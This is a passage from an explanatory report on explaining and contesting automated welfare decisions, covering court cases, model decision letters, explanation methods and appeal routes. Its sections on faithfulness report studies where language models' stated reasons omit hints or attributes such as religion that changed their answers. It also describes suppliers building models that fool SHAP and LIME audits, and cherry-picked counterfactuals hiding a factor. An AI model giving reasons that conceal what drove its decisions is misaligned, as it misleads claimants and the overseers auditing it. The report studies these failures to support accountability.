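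In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Visiting nurses could not tell people why their hours had changed. A legal aid lawyer later discovered that the software had handled some conditions, including cerebral palsy, wrongly. A claimant could hardly have guessed this from a letter that gave only a new number of hours.

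A federal judge found the state's notices inadequate in *Jacobs v Gillespie* (2016). In *Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because, when the state consulted the public on the change, its notice had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. Explaining cuts to the people affected and consulting the public before adopting a rule are separate duties, and a state can meet one while breaching the other.

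### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The district used the scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check whether a score was right. Correcting one teacher's score could also change the scores of others, which gave the district a reason not to look for mistakes.

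In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but allowed their claim about fair procedure to go to trial. He accepted that SAS was entitled to keep its methods secret, but said that if the district could not give teachers a fair way to check their scores without revealing those methods, the remedy was to stop using the scores for dismissals. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

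The ruling came from a trial court before any trial, so it binds nobody else, but it handled secrecy differently from the CJEU, which let a court see the secret and decide how much to pass on. The Houston judge did not order the secret disclosed and instead questioned whether a public body could rely on it. A benefits office has more reason to fear the Houston approach, because it could lose the use of a system it has already paid for.

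### Writing the letter

An office can meet most of these duties with one letter if it covers six points in the following order.

1. Say that a system was used. If the claimant does not know this, she will not think to ask about it.
2. Say what the system contributed. It may have chosen the file, summarised the evidence, recommended a result or decided alone. Give the name or post of the official who made the decision, if there was one.
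3. List the facts that counted, and where each one came from. "Your income" is too vague, because she needs the amount, the month and the source of the record.
4. Give the legal rule that the office applied to those facts. A high score does not belong here.
5. Explain what would have changed the result.
6. Explain how to challenge the decision, by what date, and whom to telephone.

The fifth point is easy when the rule is a fixed limit and harder when the result depends on a score. The claimant was flagged because her irregular income and late medical certificate together took her over the threshold. She would have avoided the flag if her income had been regular or if she had sent the certificate on time. If the office mentions only one of these, its answer is true but could mislead her. She cannot act on some answers, such as that she would have scored lower if she were younger, but such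 an answer might alert her lawyer to discrimination.

### Two letters about one stopped claim

Suppose the system flags the renewal of a Ms Reed. An official examines the file, finds that her recorded income is above the limit and stops her benefit. The office could send her this defective letter:

> Dear Ms Reed,
>
> We have checked your circumstances and found that you no longer qualify for your benefit. Payments will stop on 1 April.
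>
> We use advanced technology to make sure that our decisions are accurate and fair. A member of staff has reviewed your case.
>
> If you disagree with this decision, you may write to the Appeals Unit at the address above.

An adequate letter about the same decision is longer, but it still fits on one page:

> Dear Ms Reed, We have decided to stop your benefit from 1 April because our records show that your income is above the limit. A computer system chose your renewal for checking, mainly because your monthly income had changed. The system did not decide whether you are entitled. Priya Nair, a benefits officer, examined your file and made the decision. She relied on the pay your employer reported to the tax office for December (£1,400), January (£1,450) and February (£1,950), which averages £1,600 a month. Under section 12 of the Benefits Act, you can receive this benefit only if your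 income over three months averages £1,500 or less. Work expenses that your employer pays back to you do not count as income. Our total for the three months is £4,800, and you would still be entitled if the correct total were £4,500 or less. If an amount is wrong or includes expenses, please telephone us or send us your payslips. You can appeal to the tribunal free of charge until 30 April. You can also telephone our head of complaints on the number above, who can restore your payments the same day if we have made a mistake. We will send you the records we used if you ask for them.

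The letters differ on every point in the list.

| Point | Defective letter | Adequate letter |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a system | "Advanced technology", with no purpose given | A computer system chose the file |
| Contribution to the decision | Unclear; an unnamed person "reviewed" something | The system selected, and a named official decided |
| Facts and their source | None | Three monthly amounts, reported by the employer |
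| Rule | None | The income limit, and the exception for expenses |
| What would change the result | Nothing | £300 less over three months |
| How to challenge | An address, with no deadline | A deadline, a telephone number and an offer of the records |

Ms Reed remembers that her February pay included £450 for train fares. Without that £450, her three months' pay comes to £4,350, an average of £1,450 a month, so she is entitled to the benefit. She can prove this with one payslip. If she had received the defective letter, she might have spent her appeal arguing about her address or her health, or not appealed at all.

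The adequate letter would also expose a weak decision. Ms Nair could not have completed the paragraph about the rule if she had relied on the score alone. If she had never opened the file, she would have had to sign a letter containing figures she had not seen.

If each such letter took 20 minutes longer to write than the defective version, the office would need about 430 extra hours a year for the roughly 1,290 payments it stops. That is less than a third of a full-time job, and a little over an hour for each of the 390 rightful claimants who would otherwise have to guess what had gone wrong. Much of the text could be copied from the case record, provided that an official checks it. If a language model composes the reasons, the office also has to establish whether they are the ones on which the official acted.

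### When a score only chose the file

An official decided Ms Reed's case on ordinary evidence, so it is uncertain whether the law requires her letter to mention the system. If the official really did form her own view, the office probably did not "draw strongly" on the score in the sense of the SCHUFA ruling, and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions would not apply. The score determined only that someone would check Ms Reed's income, so under Article 86 of the AI Act a court would have to decide whether choosing a file for inspection substantially influences the result.

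One argument for mentioning the selection is that it affected her benefit. A neighbour with the same pay would have kept his benefit if the system had not flagged his file. The selection may also be unfair in a way that her own file cannot show. After the July update, the system wrongly flagged disabled claimants six times as often as others, and a disabled claimant who knows only that her income was too high has no reason to suspect this. One sentence in the letter and the address of the register entry would be enough to alert her.

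The AI Act will require part of this. Wendehorst and Dorffner stress the link between Article 86 and Article 26(11), which requires bodies to tell people when they use high-risk systems on them. That duty has been postponed to December 2027, along with others. A supplier can sometimes argue that its product is not high-risk because it does only minor preparatory work, and Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 would then not apply. They add that a public body cannot avoid Article 86 by claiming that it used a high-risk product only for such work. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a benefits risk score does.

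A reviewer clears about 590 of the 980 rightful claimants whom the system flags, so they never receive a letter. It is less clear whether the office should tell them about the check. A letter about a check that found nothing could frighten people, but someone checked four years in a row has a fair complaint, which she can make only if she knows about the checks. The office could tell anyone who asks whether it has flagged them, and write unprompted to people it has flagged and cleared more than once.

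### When an AI system summarised the evidence

Suppose a language model summarises a claimant's 60-page medical file in one page. In the file, a doctor notes that she can walk 200 metres on good days. The summary leaves out "on good days", and the official refuses the claim because she can walk 200 metres. A letter giving this reason would accurately state what the official thought, and the claimant could see that something was wrong. But she might blame the doctor, because she would not know that the official had relied on a summary written by software.

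The letter should therefore mention the summary and state whether the official read the original pages. It should cite the original document and page for each important fact. The official then has to open that page before she signs, which may well prevent the mistake. In this example, she would need to look at one of the 60 pages.

The office should also offer the claimant a copy of the summary, since she is most likely to notice what is missing from it. In the EU she probably has a right to one. The CJEU held in CK's case that she could obtain the credit profile the company had produced about her and the data used to produce it. A summary of someone's medical history seems to be personal data in the same way.

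### When fraud rules restrict disclosure

An office that suspects fraud has good reasons to withhold some information. If it tells a claimant that it is about to check whether he lives abroad, he may return before the visit. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU and national law restrict explanation rights to protect such checks, but the restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of the person's rights. Where relevant, the law must also provide for telling people that a restriction exists, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. The UK has a similar exemption for information whose disclosure would probably hinder the prevention of crime.

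These reasons for secrecy are much stronger during an investigation than after a decision. Once the office has stopped the payments, the claimant knows that it suspects something, and he cannot defend himself without knowing what. In *ZZ* (2013), the UK had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian nationality on grounds of public security. The CJEU held that he had to be told at least the essence of the grounds against him, even if some of the evidence stayed secret. An office would find it hard to argue that suspected benefit fraud justifies telling a claimant less.

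In the example, the office could tell the applicant in the letter that it believes he has lived abroad since June, based on card payments made there between June and September. He could then reply that he had lent the card to his son. The office could still withhold the threshold, the weight of each fact and the name of a neighbour who reported him. If the neighbour's report were the only evidence, the office would have to describe the allegation in enough detail for him to answer it, or find other evidence.

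The official should record what she left out of the letter, her legal ground for doing so, who approved it and when the restriction ends. She should also keep a complete version for the tribunal. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned trade secrets and other people's data, not fraud, but the court's objection to blanket exclusions probably applies here too, because Article 23 also requires restrictions to be proportionate. An office that marked all 1,980 flagged files "fraud: no reasons" would withhold an explanation from Ms Reed, even though nothing connected her with fraud except her employer's repayment of her train fares.

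## Checking that the explanation matches how the system decided

Ms Reed's letter told her that the system had chosen her renewal "mainly because your monthly income had changed". Someone at the office had to extract that reason from the model, and it could have been wrong. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can sound just as plausible, and a claimant who relies on it will send evidence about the wrong thing.

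### Models that people can read

The office's July model just adds up points for facts such as a late medical certificate. An official can see where each point in a claimant's score came from, so nobody has to explain the model separately. Retail banks have long used such scorecards, partly because they are easy to interpret, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026).

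Nobody can read a black-box model's reasoning directly, so its owner usually explains it afterwards with a second method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, as simpler models built on top of the original solely to explain it. Their explanations are estimates, so they can be wrong even when the original model works as intended.

The office could avoid this problem by asking the supplier for a readable model trained on the same files. Suppose the opaque model catches 1,000 wrong claims a year and the readable one catches 970, with the same number of false positives. The office would miss 30 more wrong claims but could check every reason it gave. That seems reasonable for a system that helps to stop people's benefits, though it would be harder to defend if the office missed 300 more.

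### Two correct explanations of one score

Suppose the supplier instead delivers a model in which a recent change of address and a gap in the tax record matter only in combination. A claimant with neither or just one of these scores 10, and a claimant with both scores 50. The threshold is 40, so the system flags only people with both.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which economists first developed to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Here the members are facts and the earnings are points. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the formula for the share of fact *i*:

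$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

*N* is the set of all facts, *S* is any group of them without fact *i*, and *f(S)* is the score when only the facts in *S* are present. The vertical bars mean the number of facts in a set, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The method adds the facts one at a time, measures how much the score rises when fact *i* is added, and averages that rise over every possible order.

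Two facts can arrive in two orders. If the change of address comes first, the score stays at 10. If it comes second, the score rises from 10 to 50. Each order has a weight of one half, so the share of the change of address is:

½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 20

The same calculation attributes 20 points to the gap in the tax record. The shares add up to 40 points, the difference between the claimant's score of 50 and the starting score of 10.

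A counterfactual explanation describes a difference in the facts that would have changed the result. Removing either the change of address or the gap in her tax record would bring this claimant's score to 10, and the system would not flag her.

Both explanations are correct. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) says that most explanations address why a decision was made, while counterfactuals address what would need to change. The Shapley values show the claimant that the two facts contributed equally, but not that correcting one of them would be enough. She cannot undo her move, but she may be able to get the missing tax record added, so the counterfactual is more useful to her. An auditor who wants to know how heavily the model relies on changes of address across 100,000 renewals would learn more from the Shapley values.

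Confusing the two can mislead a claimant. If the threshold were 25, she might subtract her 20 points from 50 and conclude that the system would still flag her at 30 after she corrected her tax record. In fact, her score would fall to 10 and the system would not flag her.

### Methods that disagree or hide a factor

Explanation methods that are all meant to show which facts mattered most can also conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners seemed to have no principled way to choose between them. One cause is that each method approximates the model over a different range of similar cases, as *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) showed for eight methods. Two methods can therefore give different answers without either making an error, just as a hill's slope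 can differ when measured over one metre and over a hundred.

According to *XALIGN* (2026), explanation methods may disagree where facts interact, as they do in the example above. The paper treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. The office could therefore run two methods on each flagged file and have an analyst look at any case where they identify different main factors.

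Agreement is less reassuring if someone wants to hide a factor. Hwang and colleagues left a model unchanged and only grouped people's ages into bands for the explanation method. For one person in US census data, age fell from the most important factor to the fifth. In another test, they put Black and White people into a single category, and the apparent importance of race fell almost to zero. An analyst could make either choice without meaning to hide anything.

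A dishonest supplier could design a model to mislead SHAP and LIME. Both methods test a model on many artificial cases, some of which resemble no real person, so the supplier can build a model that applies one rule to realistic cases and a harmless rule to the artificial ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an attack of this kind with models whose decisions depended solely on a protected characteristic. SHAP and LIME ranked irrelevant facts as the most important. A newer test, AXE, rated the true explanation above the false ones, but an auditor would have to know that such a test was needed.

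A simpler way to mislead people with counterfactuals is to choose which ones to disclose, because most decisions have several. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender who turns down a woman and tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor would notice. Their simulated provider claimed to pick the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases looked consistent with the stated rule, but eight of the first 100 explanations broke it. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten explanations at random will miss the problem about 43% of the time.

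An office may reasonably leave sex or age out of a letter explaining a decision, since the claimant cannot change either. But it should decide how it will choose explanations before it sees any, and separately test whether sex or age affects the results.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

A language model can write its own explanation of a decision, which an office could paste into a letter. Many models also produce a longer reasoning text before they answer. To test whether these texts match how the model reached its answer, researchers add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the model mentions it.

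In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models on multiple-choice questions that contained hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with various hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. Across 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

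These rates depend on how researchers measure them. A second way of grading the same cases gave 82.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. For a public body, the difference between the reasoning and the final answer may matter more. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. An office that kept only the answers would discard most of the evidence of what influenced them.

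*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. This is a reasonable defence of incomplete explanations, since nobody lists every influence on a decision. But it does little to reassure a claimant if the explanation leaves out the influence of her nationality.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those of a benefits office. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect. They looked for differences that shifted decisions but that the models cited in at most 30% of the changed decisions. In one pair, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version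 and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

The hidden effects of gender and ethnicity in these tests favoured women and minorities, contrary to the usual expectation of bias. Other effects could harm people who claim benefits. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when the application was in a formal tone, and 4.8 points higher when it suggested that the applicant had good English. A refused applicant would have read an explanation about her finances and had no reason to suspect that her writing had affected the decision.

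### How training and instructions change the reasons

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, examined where the style of a model's reasons comes from. They gave three fairly small models extra training, known as fine-tuning. One version of each learned from ordinary social rules about fairness and cheating, and another from rules rewritten to be selfish. The models then had to choose and justify an action in 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that favouritism had decided an appointment.

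Two people classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced each answer. The original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of its answers and moral principles in another 40%. After the selfish training, 85% of its reasons were about self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Pixtral changed similarly, though many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen changed much less, and about 70% of its reasons remained moral.

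A written instruction could override the training. When Nguyen and colleagues told the selfishly trained LLaMA to be honest and fair, all its sampled reasons appealed to moral principles. When they gave the original model a selfish instruction, 85% of its reasons were self-interested. These percentages may not carry over to benefits decisions, because there were only about 20 answers for each combination of training and instruction, and all the dilemmas came from two basic scenarios. But they show that a model's reasons can depend heavily on an instruction the claimant never sees.

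The selfish answers were also as explicit and consistent as the original model's. A tribunal might notice a muddled justification but could easily accept a clear one for a bad decision. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want public bodies and companies to log the reasons along with the training data and instructions behind them. They accept that the reasons may not reflect the model's internal process, but argue that a forum judges the account an actor offers. Their argument seems right for spotting a change across many cases. If "inconsistent evidence" appeared in 5% of refusals in June and 30% in July, the office would know to look for an altered instruction. The log would be much weaker evidence of why the model refused any one person.

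### The best case for model-written reasons

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of these reasons. It tested 18 models on the premise that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. The test used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including medical and employment ones. Five other models tried to predict each answer to the second case, with and without the explanation given for the first.

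If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has closed 30% of the gap between 70% and perfect prediction. The models' own explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that an outsider could not have guessed.

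However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. But differences in sex or race usually didn't make misleading explanations more common. In predictions of income, differences in education or occupation did, so many of the failures may reflect the difficulty of describing a complicated judgement.

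Human officials can also give reasons that don't explain how they decided, so it would be unfair to demand perfectly accurate explanations only from AI systems. An official may refuse a claim because they distrust the claimant's manner, but cite a missing form and believe that was the reason. *Judge AI* (2026), which compares a language model with human judges, points out that an AI that fully imitated judges would also give formal legal reasons that did not explain how it had decided.

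The comparison has limits, because a tribunal can question the official about what she read and hold her to her answers. A hidden preference of hers affects only the files she handles, while the same preference in a model could affect all 100,000 renewals. But an office can give a model the same file with a different nationality on it as often as it likes, whereas the official would remember the earlier version.

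### Tests that an agency or tribunal can run

The office can run four checks itself, or a tribunal can ask it to run them under an independent expert's supervision.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the exact version and inputs | That later tests examine the system that produced the decision | Why the system produced it |
| Repeat the same case | How far the result depends on chance | Whether a stable result is correct |
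| Change the fact cited in the letter | That this fact affected the result | That it was the only cause, or that the reason was false if nothing changes |
| Change a fact the letter did not cite, such as nationality | That something missing from the letter affected the result | That no other missing fact did |

The other three depend on the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of a model in its main tests and did not log which version answered. If the office did the same, a rerun eight months later might test a different model. The office's log of each case should also include the model's hidden instructions. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a date in those instructions can change a model's output, and that output stayed identical across runs when the date was fixed. A risk score is easier to reproduce, because the same formula and facts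 always give the same number.

Language models can give different answers to the same question even with settings meant to prevent this. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 hard legal questions, asking each model every question 20 times. Claude 3.5 changed its answer about which side should win at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared some of the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in either version.

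Newer models can be more consistent. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models mark the same exam answers three times. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost identical marks each time, while marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied somewhat. Small differences in wording or marks may not matter to a claimant, but a change in the decision from "pay" to "refuse" does.

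Rerunning the model a few times is not enough to rule out chance. If a model refuses a claim 90% of the time, five reruns will all end in refusal about 59% of the time, and twenty reruns will do so about 12% of the time. If the results vary, the office should not present the refusal as the only result the evidence allowed, and an official should decide the case from the beginning.

The claimant's letter gives her ability to walk 200 metres as the reason for refusal. To test this, the office changes the distance to 20 metres, leaves everything else alone and runs the case 20 times. If the refusals stop, the distance mattered. If they continue, the stated reason may be false, or a second fact, such as her savings, may have been enough on its own for the model to refuse her. To find out, the office would need to change both facts. It should not add a request for an explanation during the test,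 because asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes.

Testing whether the model relies on a fact its explanation does not mention, such as nationality, requires many case files. Suppose the office runs 1,000 past cases twice, once with the claimant as a citizen and once as a foreign national. The result is the same in 950 pairs. In 40 pairs the model refuses the claim only when the claimant is a foreign national, and in 10 only when the claimant is a citizen. It refuses foreign nationals 3 percentage points more often, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tests. But a tribunal that reran only one claimant's case would most likely see no change. That would be some evidence that nationality did not decide her claim, but almost no evidence that the model treats foreign nationals fairly.

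The test can also miss a real effect if the rest of the file still reveals the original attribute. Changing "Polish" to "British" achieves little if the claimant's school certificates are in Polish. Changing a name can have the opposite problem of altering too much, because a name rarely points to only one attribute, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes. A changed result may then reflect class or age instead of ethnicity.

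The design of the test matters too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 hiring, lending and medical requests in which only the name differed, and found no reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons. The models could also nearly always identify obvious tests, so an office should use realistic files and send them through the normal system.

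The office should also check that its test can detect a difference when there is one. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) did this with consumer complaints that it rewrote in 36 styles to suggest writers of different ages, regions, education and social class. Changing relevant facts affected the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changing the style, so style did not have a small effect simply because the systems ignored their input. The office could do the same by raising a claimant's income above the legal limit in some of its test files. If the model still recommended payment, a finding that nationality made no difference would mean very little.

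When an official makes the final decision, these tests check only the system's advice. A rerun may show that the system would have recommended paying a British claimant, but the tribunal would still have to ask the official whether she would have followed that advice.

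## Challenging a single decision

Ms Reed can prove with one payslip that her income was below the limit. She still has to get the payslip to someone who can restore her benefit, and several bodies that accept complaints about AI systems cannot restore benefits. It is harder for a claimant to prove that the system itself is unfair, because the office or its supplier holds most of the evidence.

### Seven routes and their powers

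Most people first challenge a decision with the office that made it and go to court last, if at all. The details vary by country and benefit.

| Route | Who decides | What they can order | Does payment continue? | Cost to the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | An official at the same office | A new decision | Usually not | None |
| Internal review | Usually a different official at the office | A new decision | Depends on the benefit | None |
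| Merits review | An independent tribunal | Its own decision in place of the office's | Depends on the benefit | Often none |
| Ombudsman or human-rights institution | An independent investigator | Usually only recommendations, such as compensation or a change of practice | No | None |
| Data protection complaint | The data protection regulator | Corrected data, an end to unlawful processing, fines | No | None |
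| Complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act | A market surveillance authority | Changes to a system, or its withdrawal | No | None |
| Judicial review | A court | Cancellation of an unlawful decision, usually followed by a new one from the office | Only if the court makes an interim order | Court fees, lawyers and perhaps the other side's costs |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest an automated decision, but only if the decision rests on a contract or her explicit consent. A benefits office normally automates decisions under a statute, so the safeguards have to come from that statute. Article 22C of the UK GDPR itself provides the safeguards, even for decisions made under a statute. Neither article applies if an official meaningfully reviewed the system's output. A claimant who suspects that the official simply approved it can argue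 that the review was not meaningful, and a log showing that the file was open for only 20 seconds would support her. A data protection request does not normally extend the deadline for an appeal, so it is safer to lodge any appeal at the same time.

In an internal review, the office reconsiders its own decision. Scotland calls this a re-determination, and its social security agency received 24,535 requests in the year to March 2024, according to the Scottish Government's *Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018* progress report. If the agency misses its deadline, the claimant can go straight to a tribunal, so the agency cannot block an appeal by failing to reply. Internal review is quick and cheap, but a reviewer who relies on the same faulty record will probably reach the same result.

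Merits review suits Ms Reed best. The tribunal decides her case afresh, so it can find from the payslip that her income averaged £1,450 a month and restore her benefit without knowing anything about the system. The main drawback is the wait. The UK government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* for early 2024 reports that open social security and child support cases had risen by 19% in a year, although new appeals were stable.

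Whether payments continue during that wait can matter as much as who decides. In Scotland, people who challenge a cut to certain disability benefits can get short-term assistance, which they normally keep even if they lose. Suppose the invented office uses its lower threshold and ten-minute reviews, so that officials wrongly stop 1,960 claims and rightly stop 1,440. Suppose also that 196 of the wrongly stopped claimants and 72 of the rightly stopped ones appeal. If the benefit is worth £400 a month and an appeal takes eight months, paying everyone who appeals during that time would give about £230,000 to people who were not entitled to it. It would also save 196 rightful claimants from going without £3,200 each. The cost would probably be higher, because some people would appeal just to keep the payments.

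An ombudsman examines how the office behaved, for example whether it ignored letters, and usually expects the claimant to have complained to the office first. Ombudsmen can examine many cases together, which a tribunal rarely does, but a public body can decline to follow their advice. Australia's health department, for example, only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation on aged care. Some human-rights institutions can also support a claimant in court. Article 77 of the AI Act is meant to help such bodies in the EU obtain documents about high-risk systems, though suppliers of new systems do not have to produce most of those documents until December 2027.

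A data protection regulator can order the office to correct its record of Ms Reed's February income, which might prevent another wrong decision at her next renewal, but it cannot award her the benefit.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, even if the system has never affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the act does not give the complainant a right to a decision. Until the duties for high-risk systems apply, these complaints are mainly useful against banned practices such as social scoring.

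Judicial review is usually a last resort. If the court finds the decision unlawful, the public body normally decides again and may lawfully reach the same result. In England and Wales, the court must generally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. A benefits office could therefore be found to have used its software unlawfully and still not have to pay a claimant whose income was clearly too high.

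### Who has to prove the mistake

When evidence is missing, the result often depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Kerr* (2004), a Northern Irish case about a funeral payment, the House of Lords treated a benefits claim as a joint investigation. The claimant supplies what he knows, and the department has to look for the information it is better placed to find. Mr Kerr had lost touch with his brother and sister, whose finances affected his claim, and the department could not hold its own lack of information about them against him. On that reasoning, Ms Reed should produce her payslip, and the office should produce the tax record and say where it came from.

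Discrimination law can move the burden further. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, once a claimant proves facts from which a court could conclude that the office discriminated, the office has to prove that it did not. A disabled claimant could start with the published error rates of 3% for disabled people and 0.5% for others. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an employer had to prove its pay system was fair when the system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average. The same reasoning would suit a risk score that no claimant can inspect.

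In judicial review, the claimant generally has to show that the public body acted unlawfully, which can be easier than proving that its software is biased. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never properly checked its facial recognition software for bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret, but Ed Bridges, who brought the case, did not have to prove that the software was biased.

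A claimant who needs more evidence than a payslip should ask the office in writing to preserve its log of her case and send her a copy. She should also ask where each record about her came from, how long the reviewer had the file open, what instructions any language model was given and what it wrote, and who authorised each step an AI agent took.

In the EU and the UK, much of this is personal data that she can request free of charge, though the office may have grounds to withhold the threshold. Error rates for whole groups are not her personal data, so she would have to look for them in a public register, make a freedom-of-information request or ask the court to order disclosure.

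A detailed log of an AI agent's actions may not help the person affected to challenge a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, but only one clearly described how people can challenge them. The figures do not show how common such procedures are, because the study chose sources with plenty of technical detail and companies may have procedures they do not publish. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what the agent did to her, on what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. For example, a claimant whose payments were suspended could do more with a reference number for that step than with the full log.

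The records may also be gone by the time she asks for them. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require bodies that use new high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is shorter than many appeals. If a log is missing, a court can draw an inference against the office but does not have to. In *Keefe* (2010), a ship's steward was losing his hearing, and his employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal in England held that an employer whose breach of duty had deprived him of evidence risked adverse findings. A benefits office would be most likely to face such findings if it had a duty to keep the log, or if it deleted the log after the claimant complained.

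When a record is missing, a tribunal can draw an inference only about what that record would have shown. If the office has lost its log of Ms Reed's review, a tribunal might infer that nobody read her file, but not that her income was below £1,500.

### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, millions of people had a right of appeal, but their appeals could not include evidence that would have helped them. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their income in the pandemic. The grant now pays R370 (about $23) a month to about 8 million people. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) relied on automated checks to decide who was poor enough to qualify.

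One check searched government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, for signs of income. The other queried the applicant's bank for the amount received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 failed. If the two checks disagreed, the bank's result prevailed. Neither check needs machine learning, but Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, argues that AI systems could produce the same exclusions in many other settings.

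Both checks made predictable mistakes. The bank check counted every deposit as income, so someone who borrowed R700 or held it for a relative would fail. The databases were often out of date and could list someone as employed long after she had lost her job. A 2021 report by researchers and a National Treasury team estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million eligible people out of 13 million, or about 35%.

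A rejected applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. But the regulations barred her from submitting information she had not given when she applied, and the application form had no place for extra documents. If a database wrongly listed her as employed, she could not submit her termination letter. The Citizen reports that the authorities approved roughly 112,000 of about 10 million appeals in one financial year, or about 1.1%.

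The official in charge of appeals attributed the refusals to better checks on applicants' data, and said most people now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results". *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers called a 99% rejection rate a "massive red flag". Because the tribunal could not consider new evidence, the rejection rate is weak evidence that the people who appealed were ineligible, though many of them may have been.

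The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court over the regulations. The institute says 79 grant applicants supported the case with affidavits. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the two groups on almost every point, for reasons given in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

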